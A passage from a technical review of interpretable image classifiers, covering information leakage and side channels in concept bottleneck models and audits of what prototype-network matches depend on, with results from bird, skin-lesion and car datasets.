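|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

By these measures, ECBM has almost no leakage because, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concept scores. Joint training therefore puts little pressure on the scores to encode label information. The near-zero result is accurate for the scores, but the label is computed elsewhere.

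A low CTL for the probabilities a CEM displays can mislead in the same way, because the model's final layer receives vectors. When Parisini and colleagues increased the weight on the concepts, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors held more information about other concepts.

The CBM's 0.052 also needs careful interpretation. The model's final layer learned from true concept labels, and rounding the model's concept scores did not change its accuracy, so it was not relying on the decimals. If it used any leaked information, that information was in the concept errors.

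### What leakage does to corrections

A user who corrects a concept usually replaces a score such as 0.64 with 1 or 0, which also deletes any other information the score carried. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the model's concepts, so training may store clues about it in the score for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade also deletes those clues, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

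To measure the damage, they take the accuracy of a final layer trained separately on the true concepts and subtract the accuracy of the model's own final layer when given the true concepts. They applied this to two models trained on images of simple three-dimensional objects, both with perfect concept and label accuracy. The difference was zero for the model trained with λ = 0.1 and 0.674 for the one trained with λ = 0.01. In the second model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones only rounded them, yet label accuracy fell from 100% to about 33%. The true concepts fully determined the label in this task, so a complete concept list does not prevent leakage when the concept loss is weak enough.

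Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On the bird data it was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for the Oracle Impurity Score. CTL is thus a useful but imperfect predictor of trouble with corrections.

A fall in accuracy after a correction could also mean that the model had learned the concept badly. To separate the two explanations, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" models with their own rounded answers, which removes the decimals but changes no yes-or-no value. They tested this on robot models whose concepts came from automated tools, and found that removing the decimals caused most of the loss. In a CBM with concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 7.8 points with either the true values or the model's own rounded answers. With concepts labelled by an image-and-text model, it fell by 14.7 points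 with the true values and 11.3 points with the rounded answers.

Similar losses appeared in real images. On skin lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model with automatically labelled concepts started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human-labelled concepts from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a model with automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird figures come from a single run, and poor concept recognition may account for part of the drop.

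### Remedies and their costs

Hard scores can't carry extra information in their decimals, but they also discard legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every example of one class, so uncertainty about the concept is the best clue to the label. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and rounded scores 51.9%. Their compromise is to run the encoder many times with different neurons switched off at random, round each answer and average the votes. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset and left it at 50.2% on the missing-digit task, as it should be. However, these encoders were trained on the concepts alone. Because the share of votes is still a continuous number, a jointly trained encoder might learn to pass extra information through it.

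Sequential training stops rewarding the encoder for leaking extra information, but the scores still contain some, as the 69% parity result shows. Independent training reduces leakage further because the final layer never learns to use the decimals, but it loses accuracy when the encoder makes mistakes or the concept list has gaps. On a task with 15 bird species, Moreau and colleagues measured 66.2% accuracy for an independently trained model and 91.3% for the same type of network with no concept layer.

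Parisini and colleagues found that increasing λ reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero. When λ was about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task, and leakage rose again in others. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage was also higher when the final layer was too simple for the true relation between concepts and label, because the encoder then had to compute part of that relation.

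Moreau and colleagues address both causes. They add the square of the unclipped CTL to the training loss as a penalty, and they replace each weight in the final layer with a learned curve. In tests on news articles, the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and the curves reduced it from 0.208 to 0.145, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 points or less. The curves move some complexity into a part that people can inspect, but there is more to inspect, since 195 concepts and four classes require 780 curves.

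Training against a leakage measure makes that measure weaker evidence of success, because information spread over several scores would escape the penalty. Better evidence is that the penalised model was the only one of the four compared whose accuracy kept rising as more concepts were corrected. It did not always outperform independent training. On the bird data, with a larger encoder, it had a higher CTL than the independently trained model (0.045 against 0.025) and a concept error more than three times as large, but it was 13 points more accurate.

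Decision trees can help locate leakage without removing all of it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) compares the decision paths of a tree that uses hard concepts with those of a tree that uses soft scores. The additional branches identify the groups of inputs for which the exact score matters, and a designer can decide whether to keep them. A branch such as "wing score above 0.62" shows where the leak is, but a person still has to find out what the extra information means.

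### The dispute over benign leakage

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is not suited to a concept-based model if even a flexible classifier cannot predict the label well from the true concepts and no more concepts are available to complete the list.

Espinosa Zarlenga rejects this because incomplete lists are normal in practice. The proposed alternative is benign leakage, which has two conditions. Let Kᵢ be the part of a concept's representation that a correction changes, and Rᵢ the remainder. The remainders together should supply what the concepts lack:

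I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In addition, the part that a correction changes should tell the final layer about as much as the true concept would:

I(Y; Kᵢ | Rᵢ, other representations) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other concepts)

If both conditions hold, correcting a concept preserves the additional information. An ordinary soft score cannot meet them because it is a single number, which a correction overwrites entirely.

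Leakage does not have to make corrections ineffective, but preventing this takes deliberate training. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises label errors made after every concept has been set to its true value. On the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. The two models recognised concepts about equally well, and the first model's accuracy rose with corrections. Several leaky models trained without the loss term hardly responded to corrections.

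The difference of 26 points probably overstates the effect of the missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained a final layer on the true values of 22 bird concepts, and it reached 83.6%. If the two selections of concepts are similar, much of the independent model's shortfall comes from errors in recognising concepts, and the unlabelled numbers compensate for those errors as well as for the missing concepts.

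Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky model uses its concepts much as a clean one does. On average, 4.3 of the leaky model's five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models from different training runs. But comparing the five largest weights does not measure how much the 500 unlabelled numbers contribute together.

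Another of the experiments is evidence against treating successful corrections as proof that a network's predictions are interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss and used the new term to make 22 of its neurons respond to corrections. Supplying the true concepts then raised accuracy, although the neurons matched those concepts only loosely, with an average AUC of 0.81.

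The robot benchmark also shows a limit to what leaked information can replace. About 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot that was absent from training and from the concept list. Skirzyński and colleagues found that a probe trained on these unfamiliar robots could predict from the CEM's vectors whether such feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore contained the information, but not in a form that a layer trained on familiar feet could reliably use. Even with perfect corrections, none of the four architectures outperformed an ordinary network without concepts.

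## Tracing a concept model's accuracy to its source

When a concept model identifies a bird correctly, the information about the species may come from the named concepts, from extra information in the scores for those concepts, or from a path that bypasses the scores. Saralajew and colleagues tried to separate these sources in a CBM and a CEM trained on the same photographs. With standard training, both models recognise more than 70% of the birds and get about 95% of the concepts right, but neither figure shows where the information came from.

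### Two sets of concept labels

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. For each image, one crowd worker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated how certain each answer was. The dataset also records the positions of 15 body parts.

Most concept models use a processed version of these labels. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote among the images of each species, dropped attributes that were then present in too few species, and gave every image of a species the same 112 answers. These class-level labels replace the workers' original per-image labels. If most images of a species show brown females, the class-level label for a red male is also "brown".

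The two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. In the rest, the worker did not see an attribute that the label marks as present, often because the bird's pose hid that part. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing the tail of a bird when only its head was visible. Uncertain answers explain little of the mismatch, since agreement rises only to 84% among the answers workers were sure of, which make up about 55% of the total.

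After training on class-level labels, the CBM and the CEM match those labels on about 95% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model relying only on what is visible would match about 82%, so the excess must come from recognising the species. However, a model that recognised every visible attribute could exceed 82%, because the majority vote corrects some of the workers' mistakes and the model could agree with the vote more often than they did. But when a label describes a tail outside the picture, the model can infer it only from the species.

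Class-level labels therefore work as a lookup table from species to concepts. Suppose an encoder only recognises species, gets 77% of them right, and otherwise picks a similar species whose labels differ in 20 of the 112 concepts. Its concept accuracy is 1 − 0.23 × 20/112, or about 96%. An encoder that examines wings and beaks could have the same accuracy.

The CEM's rounded scores look like entries from such a table. On average, they differ from the nearest species' list in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, and that species is correct for 70.5% of images. Accurate recognition of each part would produce the same pattern, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

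The reference level for this audit, measured on the per-image labels, is 37.5%.

### Three gaps

Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear probes to the outputs of each trained model. One probe predicts the species from the soft scores and another from the rounded scores. For the CEM, they also fitted one to the vectors that the final layer receives. Three gaps follow from the accuracies:

bypass gap = model's own accuracy − accuracy from soft scores

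discretization gap = accuracy from soft scores − accuracy from hard scores

embedding gap = accuracy from vectors − accuracy from soft scores

The original paper calls the discretization gap the "encoding gap". The figures below are percentages averaged over three training runs, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Labels | Model | Model itself | Soft scores | Hard scores | Vectors | Bypass gap | Discretization gap | Embedding gap |
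|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM's yes-or-no answers support an accuracy of 38.8%, close to the reference level of 37.5%. The decimals of the scores add 13.4 points, and information outside the scores adds another 15.3. The probe on the vectors recovers all of the model's accuracy, so the information outside the scores is in the vectors.

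The plain CBM has a smaller bypass gap than the CEM, at 1.0 point, which is less than the variation between its training runs, but its soft scores hold more information about the species. Probes on the rounded scores still reach 52.1% accuracy, almost 15 points above the reference level, so most of the extra information lies in which concepts the model marks as present, not in the decimals. Some of this excess may be legitimate, because a model can describe a bird more consistently than a single crowd worker does. Probe accuracy alone can't distinguish that improvement from species information hidden in the concept scores.

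The CBM's bypass gap of 3.6 points (last row) cannot come from a bypass, because the model's final layer receives only concept scores. The gap probably arises because the final layer was trained together with the encoder, whereas the probe was fitted afterwards. It therefore gives a rough idea of how large the method's error can be. The CEM's gap of 7.2 points with class-level labels is only twice that size, and the gap of 15.3 points with per-image labels is much stronger evidence of a bypass.

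Rounding costs almost nothing in either model trained on class-level labels, as expected when each species has its own list.

### Side channels

The CEM's vectors are a bypass of the kind usually called a side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe how it works. For each concept, the encoder computes one vector v₁ for "present" and another v₀ for "absent", and the score s mixes them:

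v = s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₀

A score of 0.9 gives a mixture of 90% v₁ and 10% v₀. Both vectors depend on the whole image and can encode any information that helps predict the label. When a user corrects the score to 1, the mixture no longer includes v₀, but everything in v₁ still reaches the final layer.

A probe on the scores can miss a model's reliance on a side channel. If the scores and the side channel each identify the label, the probe succeeds and the bypass gap is zero, even if the final layer doesn't use the scores. Debot and Marra therefore replace the side channel's value with values from the training data, chosen without regard to the current input, and average the resulting predictions. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same.

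They tested several designs, including CEMs, on two tasks. The first was labeling photographs of celebrities, where the named attributes do not fully determine the label. The second was adding pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts do determine the answer. Models tuned only for accuracy had low SIS on both tasks. On the digit task, this was true even of models whose final layers were flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts. An incomplete concept list therefore cannot be the only reason models use a side channel, and ordinary training has no term that discourages them from using one.

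A final layer that is too simple encourages reliance on a side channel, just as it encourages leakage into the scores. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two scores can express this rule. The side channel can compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", so the final layer only has to add them.

Debot and Marra reduce this reliance by penalising differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a model that classified faces as young or not, the penalty shifted much of the final layer's weight from unnamed numbers to attributes such as gray hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty did not help models with linear final layers to add digits. Those models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

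*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to switch off the whole side channel at random during training so that users can remove it later. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this kind of dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy.

SIS needs its own baseline because two unrelated predictors that each answer "yes" 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task will agree on 68% of inputs. Measuring SIS precisely also requires a large test set. An SIS measured on 1,000 inputs is accurate to within about 4.3 points at 95% confidence, according to the inequality that Debot and Marra use. Their worked example gives a margin of 2 points, which would require about 4,600 inputs.

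Even without a side channel, meaningless concepts can support high accuracy, as the tests with random mixtures showed. In the simplest case, the concept scores are weighted sums of a frozen encoder's features, and the class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, so the two steps merge into a single weighted sum of the features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 classes of images when the concept names were random strings or terms from Roman law. They add a nonlinear step before the concept scores to stop the two sets of weights from merging, and report that accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts. However, the nonlinear step does not prevent leakage.

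### Design choices that let species information into the scores

Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models from one template to find out how species information enters the scores themselves. An encoder computes features at many positions in the image, a "head" converts them into vectors, and each concept's score measures the closest match between these vectors and the concept's stored vector. The researchers trained the models on class-level labels, froze them, and used a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

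The main variable was the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a single feature. In ResNet50, a standard image network, it covers most or all of the image. BagNets limit it to a square, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

| Receptive field | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | One per concept | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
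| 33 pixels | One per concept | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 pixels | One per concept | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 pixels | One per concept | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 65% |
| 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 21% |
| 33 pixels | One per concept | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55% |

Restricting each feature to a patch of 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Much of the species information in the scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a concept such as beak colour is visible. Results for the smallest patches are harder to interpret, because a square of nine pixels cannot show the shape of a wing. Part of the fall to 16% must therefore occur because the model recognises the concepts poorly.

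Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the reference level and conclude that these scores contain roughly as much information about species as the annotations do. The match supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because the reference level comes from per-image labels, whereas this model learned from class-level ones, and the same design trained on per-image labels reached only 25%. Even if the scores and annotations contain the same amount of information about species, the information itself may differ.

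Sharing one head among all concepts made the scores worse in both respects. The template compares only the directions of vectors, so a shared vector can match two concepts at the same position, such as the colour and pattern of a wing, only if their stored vectors point in nearly the same direction. Separate heads remove this constraint.

As the previous section would predict, joint training made the scores better for identifying species but much less accurate as measures of the concepts they are named after. Adding the species loss raised the species accuracy recoverable from the scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

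These comparisons do not isolate each cause. BagNets may differ from ResNet50 in more than patch size, and the sweep omitted some combinations, including the species loss with a whole-image encoder in this template. The CBM and CEM in the earlier table also used a smaller encoder and images not cropped to the bird, so the sweep suggests where their extra accuracy came from but not exactly how much each source contributed.

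The template also fixes the lengths of the vectors. A standard CBM multiplies the cosine by both lengths, then applies a sigmoid to get the score. Suppose two birds have feature vectors in the same direction, with a cosine of 0.3 to a concept vector of length 1. If the feature vectors have lengths 5 and 10, the products are 1.5 and 3, and the scores are 0.82 and 0.95. A longer feature vector makes all of a bird's concept scores more extreme, whatever the bird looks like.

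In the standard CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that length carries species information. It probably does, but the size of the drop may have another cause. With both lengths fixed at 1, every score after the sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a final layer may learn poorly from such a narrow range. Their own template also fixes both lengths, and a probe still recovered 65% of species from whole-image features with a shared head.

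### Whether a score depends on the part it names

When a score is limited to 33-pixel patches, an auditor can tell exactly which patch produced it. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named body part. They counted only cases where the concept was present, the model had predicted it, and the part was visible.

| Body region | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
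|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model usually predicts wing and tail concepts from the head. A bird's head is a good indicator of its species, and every image of a species has the same labels, so the model can predict all of them from the head. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species. The low figures for tails and legs are weaker evidence, since these parts are small and the model computes features only every 8 pixels.

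Standard CBMs don't show which patch produced a score, so researchers have to estimate it. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) used saliency maps and checked whether the named part fell inside a 90-pixel box around the map's peak. In ordinary CBMs, the part was inside the box for only 12% to 26% of concepts, depending on the encoder. The saliency method may explain part of the failure. A model they designed to predict concepts from specific positions scored between 42% and 71%, but it was tested with its own similarity maps instead of saliency maps, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

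Removing the part a concept names is a way to test the concept's score without a map. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, the CEM's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by 0.031, and blurring a random region lowered it by 0.017. Blurring the named part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept scores would see almost no change while the prediction changed.

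The model with 33-pixel patches responded more strongly. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.437 when the named part was blurred, 0.284 when an unrelated part was blurred and 0.082 when a random region was blurred. The drop was again much larger for head concepts. Blurring head parts lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

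The CEM's small changes may simply reflect the shape of the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at its ends. A fall from 6 to 4 in the underlying sum lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982, so an auditor should also measure the change before the sigmoid. The similarity between the named and unrelated parts is better evidence than the small drop, though that similarity is also hard to measure near the ends of the scale.

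Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) also found this insensitivity on CUB, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. Blacking out the part named by a concept changed a CBM's score for that concept by 0.113 on average, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. The CBM's changes differed more on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls (0.144 for the named object and 0.095 for an unrelated one), probably in part because objects in a scene vary more independently than the parts of a bird do. Training on a wider range of concept combinations also made predictions more consistent among images with the same true value for a concept.

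Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, examined models whose concept labels come from other AI systems instead of people. After they deleted the region a concept refers to, two existing models kept 87% and 90% of the score. The one that kept 90% had learned from labels produced by an object detector that draws a box around each concept. A model trained to use the right region still kept 79%.

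### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

If an encoder infers concepts from the species, it should fail on a bird that lacks one of its species' usual attributes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents 38,400 realistic generated images in which one attribute of a known species is replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. For that bird, a CBM predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. None of the CBMs tested could reliably detect the replaced attributes, including those trained on per-image labels. People checked a sample of images for every attribute, so errors in the images are unlikely to fully explain these failures.

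Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, measured the effect on the final answer. They used computer-generated birds with five parts, where each of 50 classes has a unique combination of part variants. Training left out ten classes, but the other 40 still included every variant of every part. The researchers replaced the learned final layer with a correct table of each class's parts, and the system named a class only if the predicted parts matched exactly one class.

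On familiar classes, a jointly trained CBM identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy. On the new classes, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. When the system named a class for one of these birds, it was wrong 93% of the time with the CBM and 94% of the time with a CEM, and it usually named a familiar class. The predicted parts were consistent with one another because the encoder had filled in a combination it had learned from the familiar classes. The system gave a complete set of reasons for its wrong answers, even though its final step was correct and anyone could check it.

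The training labels caused some of this. About 41% of the training images lacked at least one part, but the standard method supplies a label for every part, so the encoder learns to infer missing parts from visible ones. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the CBM on visible parts only and ignored its predictions for parts that a separate network could not find, the error rate was still 60%.

The error rate fell to 0.4% when Ngo and colleagues cut out each part and processed it in a separate pass. This system named a class for 52% of the images. Surprisingly, the error rate was still only 0.8% when the crops were three times as wide as the part and contained 2.7 other parts on average. The researchers do not know exactly why training on the whole image does so much more harm.

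With separate crops, accuracy on familiar classes was 60.5%, compared with 69.6% for the joint CBM. The crops also leave some shortcuts possible, because the network that locates the parts still sees the whole image, and on CUB a single crop of the head is used to predict 112 attributes, any of which can stand in for another. The method was much less effective on photographs of traffic signs. For unfamiliar combinations of sign parts, it reduced the error rate among named signs from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

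## Prototype networks: testing what a match means

Each score in a concept model is at least labeled with the concept it should measure. A prototype network provides only a pair of pictures and a similarity score, so the reader has to work out what the pictures have in common. The encoder alone determines which patches count as similar.

### From photograph to species score

Each vector in ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and a prototype p is a stored vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance from p to the vector at each of the 49 positions, keeps the closest vector z and converts its distance into a similarity score:

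s = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Some later papers print the formula without the squares, so an auditor should check the code. A species' total score is a weighted sum of all the similarity scores. Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for the species' own ten prototypes and −0.5 for the other 1,990. A last stage of training then pushes most of the negative weights towards zero. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a head prototype with a score of 6.499, and the wing matched a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

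Suppose there are two species with one prototype each, and every vector has two numbers. The prototypes are p_A = (0.9, 0.2) and p_B = (0.3, 0.8), and ε is 0.0001. A photograph produces the vector (0.8, 0.2) for the bird's head and (0.4, 0.5) for its wing.

| Prototype | Squared distance to head | Squared distance to wing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.34 | log(1.01/0.0101) = 4.61 |
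| B | 0.61 | 0.10 | log(1.10/0.1001) = 2.40 |

With the starting weights, species A gets 4.61 − 0.5 × 2.40 = 3.41 and species B gets 2.40 − 0.5 × 4.61 = 0.09. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show what the 0.8 in the head vector stands for. The encoder could have computed it from the shape of the beak, the colour of the throat or the branch behind the bird. If the head vector had been (0.6, 0.2), the totals would have been 1.29 and 1.15, almost a tie. The score scale also doesn't correspond to any human sense of resemblance. A distance of 0.1 gives 4.61, and a distance of 0.01 gives 8.52.

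Two terms in the training loss shape these distances. One pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own species, and the other pushes every patch away from the prototypes of other species. Neither term measures whether two patches look alike to a person. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with drawings that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog. Earlier prototype networks could learn a single prototype that matches both the sun and the dog, because that is enough to identify the class.

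Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of a real patch. Chen and colleagues prove that if this moves the prototypes only slightly, a correct and sufficiently confident prediction does not change. Their theorem is about vectors, so it does not guarantee that the picture shows what the vector responds to.

The usual display also shows only part of the calculation. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) count 4,000 numbers that go into the total score for one bird species, made up of 2,000 similarity scores and 2,000 weights. A user who sees only the species' own ten matches has to trust that the remaining terms are negligible.

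### Changes people barely notice

If similarity scores measured visible resemblance, invisible changes to a photograph would hardly affect them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They chose a prototype that matched a sensible part of the bird, such as its head, and searched for noise that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. They limited the change in each pixel value to about 3% of its range.

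They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted a success if at least one match moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another. In the examples they show, the network still named the right species after the match for its head prototype had moved to the stomach. Training on images with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

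Image networks are generally vulnerable to noise designed to fool them. This experiment therefore shows that the encoder can produce wrong matches, but it does not measure how often that happens on ordinary photographs.

Their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to those species' training images, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. People can barely see the difference, but knowing whether an image is compressed halves the number of possible species.

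| Encoder | Accuracy when test images follow the same pattern | Accuracy on uncompressed test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to use the compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed it, similarity scores in the examples dropped sharply, although the patches looked the same as before. A user would have seen plausible pairs of heads and wings, with no indication that compression mattered.

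Compressing a random half of the training images, whatever their species, removed most of the problem. With ResNet-18, the network trained this way scored 76.3% on uncompressed images, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained network, and 74.7% on the mixed set. The remedy therefore sacrificed little accuracy, but it works only against a clue that the designer has thought of.

Changing the visible characteristics of an image can help identify what a match depends on. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much different visual characteristics contribute to the similarity between a patch and a prototype. This can expose misleading prototypes, where the similarity score depends on a different property from the one a viewer would infer from the picture. The method would not reveal a dependence on compression unless compression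 were among the characteristics tested.

### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet draws a box around each matched patch, which suggests that the score depends on the pixels inside it. The method places the box by enlarging the 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and enclosing the highest 5% of values. But each layer of the encoder combines neighbouring positions, so each position's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, grows from layer to layer. Carmichael and colleagues found that it covers the whole image in most encoders used for prototype networks. Among the earlier designs, the smallest receptive field they found was in VGG-19, where it covers about 70% of the image.

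Enlarging the map also assumes that each grid position corresponds to the same position in the photograph. If the encoder's last step swapped the rows and columns of the grid, every similarity score would stay the same, but the boxes would appear in different places.

A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a score, but not how much they affect it. To measure this, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, took the best match in each test photograph and searched for changes outside its box that would lower the similarity score. If only the pixels inside the box mattered, no such change could lower it. In ProtoPNet, the changes lowered the score by 23.7% on average and reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%.

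They also tried two changes to training. One covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The other penalizes any difference between the similarity map of the full image and the map produced when only the matched region is visible. The table gives the best version of each design. TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other, ProtoPool shares prototypes among species, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree.

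| Design | Similarity lost, standard training | Similarity lost, changed training | Accuracy on altered images, standard training | Accuracy on altered images, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |

None of these versions was less accurate on unaltered photographs, though the penalty made training take about 40% longer. On its own, covering parts of the images reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity to 5.0% on photographs of birds but had no effect on photographs of cars, where only the penalty helped.

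A model's answers can change a lot even when its best match changes little. ProtoTree's best match lost only 6.5% of its similarity, but the model's accuracy fell by 12 points, probably because the altered pixels also affected other prototypes. An auditor should therefore measure both similarity and accuracy. A small drop in either means only that a 40-step search found no effective change, and one may still exist. Even if a score depended only on the pixels in its box, the user would know where the evidence was but not which property of it the encoder had used.

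### Bird species from car pictures

Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes and left the photographs unchanged. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer, which applies the architecture behind most language models to images. Each prototype has up to four small patches. The similarity score is the sum of the cosines between these patches and the matching parts of the photograph, so it can range from −4 to 4.

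They first trained the network on birds in the usual way. They then ran 8,144 photographs of cars through the trained encoder and replaced each of the 2,000 prototypes with the most similar vector from a car part. Finally, they fine-tuned the last layer, which uses the similarity scores to predict the species. The table compares this method with a simpler one that substitutes car images for bird images in the projection step of training.

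| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, simple substitution | Car prototypes, matching and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The best model lost only 1.5 points and could still identify 200 bird species while using headlights and car doors in its explanations. In one case, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

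A model can therefore be accurate even when its prototype pictures make no sense to people, so an auditor cannot treat accuracy as evidence that the matches are meaningful. The matching step selected car parts with vectors close to the original ones, so the new vectors could play nearly the same role in the calculation. In the two-species example, suppose car patches at (0.88, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.75) replace p_A and p_B. The totals become 3.34 and 0.40, and the answer is still species A. The exchange does not prove that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, because the altered model is a different model. The bird pictures may have been good illustrations of what the original vectors responded to, even though the car pictures are bad ones.

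The results of the simpler substitution fit this interpretation. That substitution assigned the car images to species at random, so each prototype had fewer candidates and probably ended up further from a useful position. Accuracy seems to depend on where the stored vectors lie, regardless of which pictures they come from. Repeating the test with random vectors would show how much of the accuracy the refitted last layer could achieve by itself.

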